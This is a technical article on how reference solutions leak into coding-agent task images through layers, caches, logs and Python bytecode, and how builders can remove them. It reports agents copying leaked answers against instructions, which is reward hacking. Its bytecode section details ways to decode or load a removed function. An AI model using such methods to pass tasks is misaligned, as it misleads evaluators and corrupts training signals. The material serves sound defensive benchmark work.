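# Residual reference solutions in container images, build caches and working directories

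## How a solution ends up in the agent's container

A residual reference solution is the correct answer to a programming task, or something that reveals it, left in the environment where an AI agent has to find the answer itself. The people who build the environment need a correct answer to check that the task works, and they sometimes fail to remove every trace of it. The trace may be a whole source file, a compiled copy of one function, or a log line that contains the expected result.

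A coding agent is a large language model together with a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. In the loop that *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, runs the command the model returns, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no command. One of the tools is usually a shell, the text interface to an operating system, which lets the agent list, search and read every file its user account has permission to open, including files stored far from the source code it has to change.

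The agent's commands run in a container, an isolated file system and set of processes on a shared machine. A container starts from an image, which is a stored file system and its settings. One image can start thousands of identical containers, so a solution left in the image reaches every agent that attempts the task.

The agent receives a written instruction and a starting state, meaning the files that the task author wants it to see. After it stops, hidden tests run against its work and determine the reward. The agent should not be able to read these tests. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds 5,545 training tasks from open-source code, puts the tests in the container only for grading. Its reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A benchmark averages the results of rollouts into a score, while reinforcement learning adjusts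 the model so that rollouts with a high reward become more likely.

The reference solution is the task author's own correct answer, and it helps distinguish a hard task from a broken one. Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks. In the layout described in its documentation, *Overview*, the solution has its own folder: `environment/` holds the recipe for the image, `solution/` holds the script that solves the task, and `tests/` holds the script that grades it. To check a task, a builder can run Harbor's Oracle agent, which copies the solution folder into the container at run time and runs the reference solution instead of a model. The image therefore does not need to contain the solution, and when it does, the solution was added in a step before the run.

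### What each construction step can leave behind

Builders use different tools, but the work usually comes down to five steps.

1. Fetch the project. The builder copies a repository into the image, often with its history. A second checkout in a temporary folder, or a downloaded archive of the source, can stay behind.

2. Install the dependencies and build the project. Installers compile code, may copy the project into a second folder, and keep downloaded packages in a cache. A newer release of the same project can also arrive this way, if another package depends on it. For its runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes masking other installed copies of the target package, along with caches and stray patch files.

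3. Apply the reference solution and run the hidden tests. The tests must fail on the starting state and pass with the solution in place. SWE-bench's *Quick Start Guide* gives a command that runs the "gold" patches, its name for the reference solutions, through the grader. If the check takes place in the container that the builder later saves, it can leave the patch, the solution script, the test files, compiled code and test logs.

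4. Restore the starting state. A builder who does this with Git, the usual version-control program, gets back the files that Git tracks. Projects normally tell Git to ignore compiled files and caches, and a reset leaves ignored files where they are.

5. Store the image. Whatever is still on the disk becomes part of it, and a file that the builder deleted in a late step may survive in an earlier layer, one of the archived sets of file changes that make up an image.

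The third step deserves the most suspicion because it deliberately puts the answer in a container. *FACET* (2026), a system for generating terminal tasks, runs the untouched starting state and the reference solution in separate clean containers, and never accepts a task from a container that someone has been debugging in. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) run a script to remove leftovers from each environment before testing it, then run the script again at delivery to remove anything the testing created.

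Checking is still worthwhile because it can catch faulty tasks before they ship. Wu and colleagues ran 762 candidate tasks with the reference patch applied, and all of them passed. They also ran an agent that changed nothing, which should have scored zero on every task but did so on 754. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the removed code, so the security tests passed trivially.

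### Tasks built before a fix and tasks made by removal

How much of this applies to a task depends mainly on whether its image contained the solved version (the project with the reference solution in place) before it contained the starting state.

SWE-bench is the standard example of a benchmark that builds its tasks from code that predates the fix. It takes 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories and gives the agent each project as it stood just before developers merged the change that resolved the issue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published optimised images for the benchmark, reproduces the set-up script for one task on Django, a web framework. The script clones the repository, resets it to the commit before the fix, removes the link to the remote repository and then installs the project. Anything the installer compiles therefore comes from code without the fix. The reference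 solution is a separate patch, and no step of the build requires it.

Leaks in such tasks are therefore accidental. A builder may validate in the wrong container, or a dependency may pull in a later release. An optimisation can also put newer code in the image. To save space, Epoch AI cloned the latest version of each repository in a lower layer that many tasks share, then reset it to the right commit in a layer above. An agent in a running container does not see the newer files because Docker, the most common container software, reads each file from the topmost layer that has it, as LogicStar explains in an account of the same images.

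Some tasks are made by deleting a feature from a complete, working project and asking the agent to write it again. Because the solved version exists first, anything the project's tools compiled, installed, cached or logged before the deletion can still contain the feature. Deleting lines from the source files doesn't affect those copies, so the builder has to know that each one exists in order to remove it.

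Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had difficulty removing solutions from the images for *ProgramBench*, a benchmark in which the agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same. At first they compiled each program in the image and had a language model write a script to delete the source and everything derived from it. The scripts removed source code well but often missed build outputs and hidden files, even after the model's instructions named specific caches and folders, and agents later found what remained. Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports a similar case in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. During training on what the company calls feature deletion, its model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the name and parameters of a deleted function.

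Removal is still attractive because it doesn't require a record of past bug fixes. Ye and colleagues needed only source code as input, and drew their tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal because a complete feature often develops over several code changes, so no single change contains it.

### How FeatureBench removes a feature

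FeatureBench has 200 evaluation tasks from 24 Python repositories. A person writes the installation commands for each repository, which takes about three minutes. Scripts then install the full repository in a Docker image and run all later steps inside that image. The sample configuration, for the LitGPT library, installs the project with `pip install -e`, an "editable" installation that links to the source folder instead of copying it.

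Next, the scripts run the repository's test files and record which function calls which. One test file becomes the fail-to-pass test, which must fail once the feature is removed and pass once the agent has rebuilt the feature. Up to five others become pass-to-pass tests, which must pass before and after. A language model picks out the functions that the fail-to-pass file actually tests. The scripts then follow the recorded calls outwards from those functions. They leave in place any function that the pass-to-pass tests also used and mark the others for extraction, stopping when they run out of functions or reach a limit drawn at random between 3,000 and 5,000 lines. The marked code becomes `patch.diff`, the reference solution. In the version of the task that keeps the surrounding project, the solution averages 790 lines across almost 16 files.

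To prepare a rollout, the scripts start the image, use `patch.diff` to strip the feature from the original repository, and delete the fail-to-pass test file. In a harder version of the task, they delete the whole repository. By then, Python has already imported and run the solved version during tracing. Python saves bytecode, the compiled form of a program, for the modules it imports unless someone switches this off. Zhou and colleagues verify that the stripped project passes the pass-to-pass tests, that it fails the fail-to-pass tests, and that putting the patch back makes everything pass. These behavioural checks establish that the feature no longer runs, but a readable copy of it could still be in another folder.

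Zhou and colleagues search the logs of finished rollouts and flag any agent that ran a command to read files under Python's library directory. Their search patterns would catch an agent that opens an installed package, but not one that reads bytecode beside the project's own source files. *Same Model, Different Harness*, which used FeatureBench to compare harnesses, mentions deleting the hidden tests and their bytecode before the agent started. This suggests that compiled files were present, but does not show how many contained a removed feature.

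### Why a leftover matters

An agent that copies the answer receives the same reward as one that works it out. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour, and copying a leftover solution fits that definition. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judges such cases by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the instructions forbade the shortcut. It is concerned that the score may no longer predict how the model will do on real work, where there is no finished answer to find. Comparisons between models also become less reliable, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the task scores lower than one that looks for the answer. In CAISI's own evaluations, agents found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of computer-security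 challenges, in a configuration file that had been left accessible to them.

A faulty training task can affect how a model behaves on later tasks. Rogero calls it almost tautologically true that successful cheating strengthens the tendency to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Gui gave finished models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects, in a container with no network access and no trace of the fix. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer at some point. When they found nothing in the repository, they searched system directories, installed packages and caches. Gui takes this to be a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked solutions. That inference is reasonable, but he observed only the finished models, not their training, and he chose the tasks because they were hard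 enough to provoke the behaviour.

Solutions left over from construction differ from three other ways of getting an answer without working it out. An answer memorised in training is in the model before the rollout begins, and Gui counts reproducing it as honest work. Later commits in the repository history come from the project's developers, who fixed the problem after the starting state. A download arrives over the network during the rollout, so cutting the connection stops it, whereas a leftover solution stays readable offline.

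### An example: the `intervals` package

In an invented example task, the builder removes the function `merge_spans` from `spans.py`, a file in a small Python package called `intervals`, and asks the agent to write it again. The function joins overlapping ranges of numbers. The solved `spans.py` has 4,812 bytes, and the starting file has 3,977. A hidden test calls `merge_spans` with the ranges (1, 4) and (3, 9) and expects `[(1, 9)]`.

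Suppose the builder installs the package, runs the tests, deletes the function, confirms that the hidden test now fails, and stores the image. The image may still hold bytecode that Python compiled from the 4,812-byte file, a full copy of the package in the installation folder, and a test log containing `[(1, 9)]`. The installed copy gives an agent the entire function. The log gives it only one expected value, but that is enough to pass that one test by returning a fixed answer.

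| Where remains lie | What could remain of `merge_spans` | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder and temporary folders | A patch, a solution script or a backup of `spans.py` | The agent, with ordinary file commands |
| Bytecode and build outputs | The compiled function | The agent, usually after some decoding |
| Installed copies and package caches | The complete 4,812-byte `spans.py` | The agent, if its user account may open the folder |
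| Settings files, logs and error messages | The expected value `[(1, 9)]` | The agent, with ordinary file commands |
| Earlier layers of the image | A `spans.py` that a later step overwrote, or a deleted script | Anyone who can download and unpack the image; normally not the agent inside a running container |
| Build cache on the builder's machine | Results of any step that used the solved version | People and programs with access to that machine; the agent only if the builder connects the cache to the container |

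## Files deleted in a later image layer

Builders sometimes copy the reference solution into an image, use it to check the tests, and delete it in a later step. An agent in the container will not find the file, but the image still contains it, because later steps add new layers without changing the one that holds the solution.

### How a layer records a deletion

Most container tools follow the standards of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body. OCI's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset* defines a layer as a tar archive (a single file that contains many others) of the differences between two states of a file system. A tool compares the files before and after a build step, then packs those the step added or modified. If a file was modified, the layer includes the entire file, even if only one line changed.

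To record a deletion, the tool adds a whiteout, an empty file named `.wh.` followed by the deleted file's name. If a step deletes `/etc/my-app-config`, its layer contains `etc/.wh.my-app-config`. Whiteouts affect only the layers beneath them. An "opaque" whiteout, named `.wh..wh..opq`, hides everything that lower layers put in a folder.

Deleting a file in a later layer leaves the earlier layer's archive unchanged. Overwriting a file does too, so the earlier layer keeps the complete old version and the later layer contains the complete new one.

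A file created and deleted in the same step never enters a layer, because it exists neither before nor after the step. Some builders therefore chain their commands to clean up within the same step. This doesn't work for a file that arrived through `COPY`, which is a step of its own. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes the classic mistake, in which a recipe copies in `.npmrc`, a settings file that can hold a password for a package registry, and deletes it in the command that installs the packages. The layer from the `COPY` step still contains the file and any password in it.

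### What a running container sees

On Linux, Docker commonly combines the layers with overlayfs, a part of the Linux kernel that presents several folders as one. *Overlay Filesystem* (Brown), the kernel's documentation, describes an upper folder that programs can write to and one or more lower folders that never change. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns the version in the topmost folder that contains it. When a program deletes a file that exists in a lower folder, the kernel records a marker called a whiteout in the upper folder and ignores the lower file from then on. A directory listing of the combined folder, called the merged view, shows neither the file nor the whiteout.

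Edits during a rollout work the same way. Before an agent changes a file from the image, the kernel copies that file into the container's own upper directory, so the image stays the same.

Removing the solution only when the container starts also leaves the solved version in the image, as in FeatureBench.

### The deleted solution in `intervals`

Suppose the builder of the `intervals` task has a folder called `solved/`. It contains the complete package, the hidden tests, and a script named `solve.sh` that writes the function `merge_spans`. The recipe for the image is:

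```
FROM shared-python-base
COPY solved/ /work/
RUN cd /work && python -m hidden_tests > test.log
COPY starting/spans.py /work/intervals/spans.py
RUN cd /work && rm -r solve.sh test.log hidden_tests intervals/__pycache__
```

Each step after the first line writes one layer.

| Build step | Files in its layer | Whiteouts in its layer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy `solved/` | `spans.py` (4,812 bytes), `solve.sh`, `hidden_tests/`, the rest of the package | None |
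| Run the tests | `test.log`, bytecode of the package and the tests | None |
| Copy the starting file | `spans.py` (3,977 bytes) | None |
| Delete the leftovers | None | `.wh.solve.sh`, `.wh.test.log`, `.wh.hidden_tests`, `.wh.__pycache__` |

A container started from this image shows the 3,977-byte `spans.py` and the untouched files of the package. Any search the builder runs inside it will not find the reference solution. The last step still made the image slightly larger, because it added four markers.

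To see the rest, the builder saves the image to a file and lists the layers one at a time:

```
docker save intervals-task -o image.tar
mkdir saved && tar xf image.tar -C saved
tar tvf saved/<path of one layer>
```

The `manifest.json` file in the saved image lists the path of each layer. The listing for the `COPY solved/` step shows `work/solve.sh` and a `spans.py` of 4,812 bytes, and the builder can unpack that layer to get the whole function. The whiteouts in the last step's layer also show which files someone wanted to remove.

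Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked passwords and keys, shows the same thing with a small web application. The scanner reported a cloud access key in `/app/.env`, but the file was not visible from a shell in the running container. Using a version of the recipe that copied the file in and then deleted it, the company recovered the file by saving the image and unpacking the `COPY` layer. It also uses Dive, a program that shows which files each build step added, changed or deleted, so the builder doesn't have to read the archives by hand.

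### Who can read a deleted file

An ordinary process in a container can access only the merged view of the image layers, so an agent with a shell cannot open the deleted `solve.sh`, even as root. Reading the file requires access to the layer itself or a mistake by the system that prepared the container.

Anyone with permission to pull the image from its registry, the server that stores and distributes images, can download the layer. watchTowr's *Layer Cake* explains how a security company collected the files of 22,000 Docker images without running any of them. Its program fetched each image's manifest, which lists the layers by hash (a fingerprint computed from the content), then downloaded the layers individually. Public images can be pulled without an account. An agent could do the same from inside its container if it could connect to the registry, so a public task image is another reason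 to restrict the network during rollouts.

The layers are also stored on the machine that runs the containers. Docker keeps each one in its own folder in an image store, as watchTowr shows. An account that can read the store or give commands to the container engine can read every deleted file. Agents normally have neither kind of access, but a builder might grant it without thinking about layers, for instance in a task where the agent has to start its own containers.

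The third possibility is that a system unpacks the layers incorrectly. OCI requires tools to carry out the whiteouts when they apply layers, not just extract the archives. Docker does this, but some platforms convert images into another form, such as a virtual machine disk, and the conversion then has to handle whiteouts itself. If it only extracted the `intervals` archives in order, `spans.py` would be correct, since the newer copy replaces the older one, but `solve.sh` would be back in `/work`, next to an empty file called `.wh.solve.sh`. OCI reserves the prefix `.wh.`, so a correctly unpacked image contains no files whose names begin with it. A builder can search the finished sandbox for such names, and any match is a sign that deleted files may have returned.

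That search won't catch every error. A GitHub bug report for *ggcr*, a software library for handling images, describes a problem with a function that merges all layers into one file system. In the reported test, a layer deleted the folder `a/b/` with an opaque whiteout on `a/`, but the merged result still contained `a/b/`. If that folder had held a solution, merging the layers would have made it visible to the agent.

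There appears to be no published case of an agent obtaining a reference solution from a deleted layer. The recorded cases involve easier routes. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent and model on the SusVibes benchmark, with the repository history in place and the network open. The agents were told not to retrieve the reference implementation, but they did so in 16% of runs, and in as many as 40% of one model's runs. Most of these agents read the Git history, and others found an installed copy of the package. In Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, the two most common patterns were looking up the fix on the web (57% of trajectories) and searching the Git history (9%). *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of training environments that found 60 that returned some form of the reference to the model, most often in feedback text.

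These audits were not designed to test access to layers, so they can't rule it out, but the result is what one would expect from how containers work. For an agent without network access, leftover files in the merged view are the more urgent problem. Deleted files matter more when the builder publishes the image, because anyone can then extract the solutions from its layers, share them, or collect them as training data.

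### Settings and build history

Each image also has a configuration, a text file stored separately from the layers. According to OCI, it includes the application's arguments and environment. Build tools record the command for each build step in this file, and deleting files from the image does not change that record.

GitGuardian, another company that searches for leaked credentials, built an image in which a `RUN` command wrote a database address, including the password, to a text file. The password then appeared in both the file's layer and the build history. A task builder makes the same mistake by writing the solution in the recipe, for example with an `echo` command that creates `solve.sh` or an editing command that contains the text of `merge_spans`. Running `docker image history --no-trunc` prints the full text of these commands.

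Build arguments, which a builder declares with `ARG` and sets at build time, have the same weakness. Truffle Security warns that Docker stores their values in the image history. If the `intervals` builder passed the expected result `[(1, 9)]` as an argument to a test step, anyone with the image could look it up.

An agent in the container does not normally see the configuration or the history, because they are not part of its file system. However, the container engine passes variables set with `ENV` to the processes it starts, so the agent can read them by running `env`. Engineers at Microsoft (2025) describe a customer whose applications commonly passed a credential in through `ARG` and then copied it to an `ENV` variable. In a task image, that copy would let the agent read a value that was otherwise hidden from it.

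In a large scan of Docker Hub, the default public registry, GitGuardian traced 65% of the secrets in image configurations to `ENV` instructions, and 78% to `ENV`, `RUN` and `ARG` combined.

### Layers that stay in the registry after the tag has moved

When a builder discovers a leak, the obvious response is to build a clean image and push it under the same tag, the readable label people use to request a version. The tag then points to the new manifest. The old layers are no longer listed, but the registry keeps them until it next clears unused data.

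GitGuardian uses the term "zombie layers" for layers that a registry keeps after they are removed from an image, and it measured how long they last. It pushed an image to four registries, removed a layer, pushed the altered image under the same tag, and then tried to download the missing layer by its hash. Three of the registries still supplied the layer after a month, while the fourth removed it after 17 days. On Amazon's registry, the company also tried a setting that prevents anyone from overwriting a tag. The registry rejected the new manifest as intended, but only after it had accepted the layers, so even a failed push can leave data behind.

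Retrieving an old layer requires its hash, which anyone who saved the manifest before the correction has. Machines that pulled the old image may also keep their copies, and will continue to use them if their task list identifies the image by its digest (the hash of the manifest) instead of its tag. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle 20 consecutive requests on one repository, starts its containers from fixed digests and mirrors the images to an archive that does not allow changes. This is good practice for reproducing results, but a correction reaches users only when they switch to a new digest, and the old images remain available.

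GitGuardian advises revoking exposed credentials immediately, whatever happens to the layer. A reference solution cannot be revoked, so if a public image contained one, the builder should assume that somebody has it and decide whether the task can still serve as a test.

### How often builders leave things behind

Nobody seems to have counted the reference solutions in the layers of task images, but researchers have counted leaked credentials in public images. The credentials get there in much the same way.

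In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023), Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues searched 1,647,300 layers from 337,171 images for private keys and API secrets, which are access codes for online services. The images came from Docker Hub and from private registries that anyone could reach over the internet, which the team found by scanning in August 2022. They compared files and environment variables with patterns for both kinds of secret, then discarded test keys and placeholders. They found 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets in 28,621 images, or 8.5% of those searched.

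Most API secrets came from files that someone copied in, but most private keys came from commands that ran during the build. Layers that installed OpenSSH, a remote-login program whose installer generates a key automatically, contained 30% of the keys. Similarly, Python can save bytecode of the solved version without the task builder requesting it.

In the last quarter of 2024, GitGuardian scanned the configurations of about 15 million images on Docker Hub and downloaded 16 million layers, about 50 TB of data. To limit the volume, it took only layers from `COPY` and `ADD` steps and left out the largest. It found 1.2 million different secrets, and about 3 million images contained at least one. Of the 500,000 secrets it could test, 100,000 still worked.

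The company reports that 99% of the secrets were "only present in layers", meaning that they were not in the configuration files. This does not mean that a later step had deleted 99% of them, and many must have been in files visible in any container.

In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) of the security company Binarly examined image layers individually to recover secrets from deleted files, which are missing from the final file system. They covered more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, chosen mainly because a leak there could do serious damage. Their search patterns produced 98,816 candidates, but more than 50,000 came from seven files of application data. Automatic checks, which existed only for some types of credential, confirmed 199 as valid.

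The three studies show that sensitive files often end up in images, including those from experienced organisations, and that searching the layers can find them. None of the studies reports what share of secrets survived only in a deleted file.

The percentages don't carry over to reference solutions. Task builders know that they have an answer to hide, which should make them more careful than the average Docker user. But every build of a feature-removal task contains the answer at some point, while most software projects have no reason to copy in a private key. Solutions are also harder to detect than keys, which have recognisable formats. `merge_spans` looks like any other function, so a credential scanner would miss it.

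### Flattening or rebuilding

Flattening an image merges its layers into one that holds only the final files. Wu and colleagues flatten each image after running their clean-up script, so that nobody can recover the deleted files from earlier layers. In OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, setting `imageOptimizationPolicy` to `SkipLayers` merges the layers of a build, as Red Hat describes in *How to squash OpenShift Docker build layers to remove secrets*.

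Flattening removes only files that later layers already hide. In the `intervals` image, it would remove `solve.sh`, the test log and the 4,812-byte `spans.py`. But if the builder had forgotten to delthe `__pycache__` folder, the flattened image would still contain the compiled function. The builder therefore has to clean up before flattening. The builder should also compare the container's file list before and after flattening, in case the tool has restored a deleted folder, and check the new image's configuration, since the tool may carry over old variables or history.

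Rebuilding means changing the recipe so that the solution never enters the published image. The builder can copy in only the starting state and run the checks in a separate container, or use a multi-stage build, which copies only selected files from earlier stages into the final image. The published image then contains no deleted solution to recover, and the base remains a separate layer that other tasks can share.

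Rebuilding is the better choice for new tasks. It is less attractive for an old image whose recipe is missing or no longer works, perhaps because a package has disappeared from the internet. A rebuild can also install newer dependencies, which may change the task's difficulty or break it. Flattening preserves the file system that the builder has already tested. After either method, the builder should run the reference solution and an agent that does nothing, as for a new task. The old image stays in the registry until someone deletes it.

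### What flattening costs in storage

Layers save space because a registry or machine stores each one only once, however many images use it. The Docker Hub images that Pagani and Ivanov selected referred to 3.6 PB of layers in total, but only 350 TB when each distinct layer was counted once.

Suppose 1,000 task images share a 2 GB base, and each adds 50 MB. With the layers intact, the total is 2 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 52 GB. If the builder flattens every image completely, each has its own copy of the base, and the total is 1,000 × (2 + 0.05) = 2,050 GB, about 39 times as much. The builder can also merge only the task's layers and leave the shared base unchanged.

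| Method | Storage for 1,000 images | Deleted files that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all layers | 52 GB | All of them |
| Flatten each image completely | 2,050 GB | None |
| Merge only the task's own layers | About 52 GB | Only those in the shared base |

Merging the task's own layers is usually the sensible compromise. The total may fall slightly below 52 GB, since the deleted files no longer take up space. But merging them is only enough if the base never contained a solution. Epoch AI's SWE-bench images would not qualify, because the code in their shared layer is newer than the tasks.

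The base also has to be the same layer in every image. When GitGuardian built the same `COPY` step twice, the contents matched but the hashes did not, because the archive records when each file was written. A builder who rebuilds the base for each task could therefore store 1,000 copies of it, even without flattening any images. It is safer to build the base once and refer to it by digest.

Large training systems have to distribute the images as well as store them. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, streams parts of an image from shared storage as a container needs them, so each machine doesn't have to copy the whole image. This makes large flattened images more practical to run. The shared storage must still hold the full 2,050 GB, unless it can store identical parts of different layers only once.

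### Settings that a simple export loses

A common way to flatten an image by hand is to start a container, export its file system as a tar archive, and import the archive as a new image. The archive contains files and nothing else. Everything in the image configuration is lost unless the builder sets it again:

- environment variables, including `PATH`, which tells the shell where to find programs
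- the working directory
- the user account that processes run under
- the start command and its arguments
- declared network ports and storage volumes
- labels, and the signal that stops the container.

Some of these losses are obvious. If `PATH` pointed to a special Python installation, the tests will fail or use the wrong version. A missing user account is harder to notice because Docker then runs everything as root and the task still works. But the agent can now open folders that file permissions had blocked, including any that hold leftover files.

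An export also discards the recorded build commands. This helps if they contained part of the solution, but it leaves later auditors no record of how the image was built, so the builder should keep the build recipe where the agent cannot reach it. Before publishing, the builder can use `docker inspect` to compare the old and new images' configurations, then restore each setting the task needs and leave out any variable that reveals an answer.

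## Compiled bytecode and build outputs

When the builder of the `intervals` task removes `merge_spans` from `spans.py`, files that tools generated from the solved version stay on disk. They may include bytecode, a copy of the module in a build folder, and a coverage report that reproduces the source line by line.

Some of these outputs contain the source word for word. Others contain a compiled form, which an agent has to decode to read but can sometimes run without understanding.

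### Where Python keeps its bytecode

Python compiles each module (a file of source code) before running it and saves the result so it can skip the work next time. It used to put `spans.pyc` beside `spans.py`. *PEP 3147* (Warsaw, 2009), a Python design document, introduced the present layout, which puts compiled files in a `__pycache__` folder next to the source and includes the interpreter's version in each file name. Python 3.13 writes `__pycache__/spans.cpython-313.pyc`, and any other version writes its own file beside it.

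According to *Rules on bytecode generation*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, Python saves bytecode when a program imports a module or someone starts one with `python -m`, but not when someone runs a script by its file name. A builder who runs `python solve.py` therefore leaves no bytecode of `solve.py`, but may leave bytecode of every module the script imports. Running the hidden tests on the solved version compiles the reference solution in the same way. The installer pip also compiles the packages it installs.

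### What the header records

A `.pyc` file consists of a 16-byte header followed by the compiled code. Peterson (2017), in *PEP 552*, defined the header's present form, which Python has used since version 3.7. Suppose the `intervals` builder ran the tests with Python 3.13 and forgot to delete `intervals/__pycache__`. The header could contain these values:

| Bytes | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
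| 0–3 | Magic number | `F3 0D 0D 0A` | The bytecode format of Python 3.13 |
| 4–7 | Flags | `00 00 00 00` | The next two fields are a time and a size |
| 8–11 | Modification time of the source | `24 63 A5 69` | 2 March 2026, 10:15:00 UTC |
| 12–15 | Size of the source | `CC 12 00 00` | 4,812 bytes |

Python writes the lowest byte of each number first, so `CC 12 00 00` is hexadecimal 12CC, or 4,812. The `spans.py` in the starting state has 3,977 bytes, which would appear as `89 0F 00 00`, so Python must have compiled the bytecode from another version of the file. The header doesn't show which version. It might be a harmless earlier draft, but the mismatch gives an inspector a good reason to open the rest of the bytecode file.

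The modification time is weaker evidence, because copying a file or checking it out with Git can change the time without changing the file's contents. Equal sizes don't prove that the versions match, because a bug fix that replaces `<` with `>` leaves the size unchanged.

If the lowest bit of the flags is 1, the last eight bytes of the header hold a hash of the source instead of the time and size. An inspector can hash the current `spans.py` with Python's `importlib.util.source_hash` and compare the result with the stored hash.

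Older `.pyc` files have a different header layout. The header gained the source size in Python 3.3 and the flags in 3.7 (Storchaka, 2018, *Add more information in the header of pyc files*). In Python 3.3 to 3.6, the header is 12 bytes long and the size is in bytes 8–11. This matters for tasks that use old releases of a project, since these often need an old Python. The magic number changes with every feature release and shows which layout applies. A builder can run the same comparison over every `.pyc` file in an image.

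### When a leftover disappears

Before loading bytecode, Python by default compares the stored time and size with those of the source file, as Python's *The import system* explains. If either differs, Python recompiles the source and overwrites the old bytecode file.

The first import of `intervals` in a container therefore destroys the compiled `merge_spans`. An inspector who runs the tests before opening `__pycache__` will find a header that records a source size of 3,977 bytes and no trace of the function. An agent can also destroy the leftover by running the tests before it looks around, so the same leak may help some rollouts and not others.

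But the image doesn't change, so the next container starts with the old file. The inspector should read the headers from the image, or in a fresh container before running any of the project's code.

Several things can stop Python from replacing the old file:

- A different version of Python compiled it. The new import writes a file with another name.
- The agent's user account may not write to the folder.
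- Someone set `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE`, a variable that stops Python from saving bytecode. Builders use it to keep images clean, but if they set it only after running the tests, it protects the leftover.
- The source file no longer exists.

If a module's source file has been deleted and only its bytecode in `__pycache__` remains, Python won't import the module. Warsaw chose this behaviour so that nobody would run old code by accident. Anyone with permission can still read the bytecode file, which stays until somebody writes a new source file with the same name and imports it. Deleting a whole module can therefore preserve its bytecode for longer than deleting one function would.

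An agent can also run the old code without reading it. Python ignores a `.pyc` file in `__pycache__` if its source is missing, but imports one that is stored where the source would have been. If the agent moves the compiled file to `intervals/spans.pyc` and deletes `spans.py`, the solved version works again. Python's `importlib` also includes a class, `SourcelessFileLoader`, that loads bytecode from a path the program chooses. A new `spans.py` of a few lines could use it to load `merge_spans` from a renamed copy of the old `.pyc`.

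Whether either trick earns a reward depends on the grader. Wu and colleagues copy only the agent-editable files into a second container and rebuild the project there, so a `.pyc` hidden elsewhere in the first container would not be copied.

### When Python runs old bytecode by mistake

Python can also load out-of-date bytecode. Peterson's format includes "unchecked" files, which are flagged so that Python loads them without checking the hash. They suit systems in which a package manager keeps the bytecode consistent with the source. The change note *Added ability to select bytecode invalidation mode of generated .pyc* shows that the installer uv can produce them, although files with a time and size remain the default.

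If the `intervals` image contained such a file, `merge_spans` would still run after the builder removed it from `spans.py`. The builder would notice, because the hidden test would pass on the starting state. The task would be broken as well as leaky, because Python would ignore whatever the agent wrote in `spans.py`.

Bayer (2017), in *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds*, reported a rarer failure. The bytecode header stores the source file's modification time in whole seconds, so if a file changes twice within a second and its length stays the same, Python keeps using the old bytecode. People editing by hand almost never do this, but an automated builder might, particularly if it gives every file the same modification time to make its images reproducible. A reference solution that changes `<` to `>` would then stay active after the builder reverses it. Running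 an agent that does nothing also exposes this error, because the agent gets a reward.

### Reading `merge_spans` from its bytecode

Suppose the builder deleted this function:

```
def merge_spans(spans):
    """Join overlapping ranges and return them in order."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(spans):
        # touching ranges also count as overlapping
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
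            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

An agent that searches the project for the name with grep may get a hint straight away, because names in a `.pyc` file are plain text and grep reports that the binary file matches. Other search tools skip binary files and anything Git ignores, so an agent that relies on them can miss the file.

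To read the code, the agent needs only modules that come with Python:

```
import marshal, dis
data = open("intervals/__pycache__/spans.cpython-313.pyc", "rb").read()
dis.dis(marshal.loads(data[16:]))
```

The last line skips the header, restores the code object (Python's internal record of a compiled piece of code) and prints its instructions. It doesn't import `intervals`, so the old file stays in place. The agent needs the Python version that wrote the file. The module's code object stores its functions' code objects among its constants, and `dis` prints those too. *Constants, Names, and Locals* describes the same structure for functions inside functions.

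| Part of the code object | What it contains for `merge_spans` |
|---|---|
| Parameter and local variables | `spans`, `merged`, `start`, `end` |
| Functions and methods it uses | `sorted`, `max`, `append` |
| Numbers | −1, 0 and 1 |
| Docstring | The complete sentence |
| Origin | `/work/intervals/spans.py` and the function's first line |
| Instructions | Every operation in order |

Sometimes the constants alone are nearly enough to reconstruct a solution. Leanpub's *Code Objects* prints the compiled record for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. Its constants include 3, 5, "Fizz", "Buzz" and "FizzBuzz". The record also gives the full path of the source file on the author's computer. In a task image, an agent could follow such a path to a second copy of the project that the builder forgot to delete.

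For the comparison in the middle of `merge_spans`, the instructions look like this, slightly simplified:

```
LOAD_FAST            start
LOAD_FAST            merged
LOAD_CONST           -1
BINARY_SUBSCR
LOAD_CONST           1
BINARY_SUBSCR
COMPARE_OP           <=
POP_JUMP_IF_FALSE    (to the else branch)
```

The first instruction puts `start` on a stack of working values. The next five get the end of the last range in `merged`. Python then compares the two numbers and jumps to the `else` branch if `start` is larger. The agent learns from `<=` that the ranges (1, 4) and (4, 9) become (1, 9), where `<` would have kept them separate. Hidden tests often check such borderline cases, which the task description may not mention.

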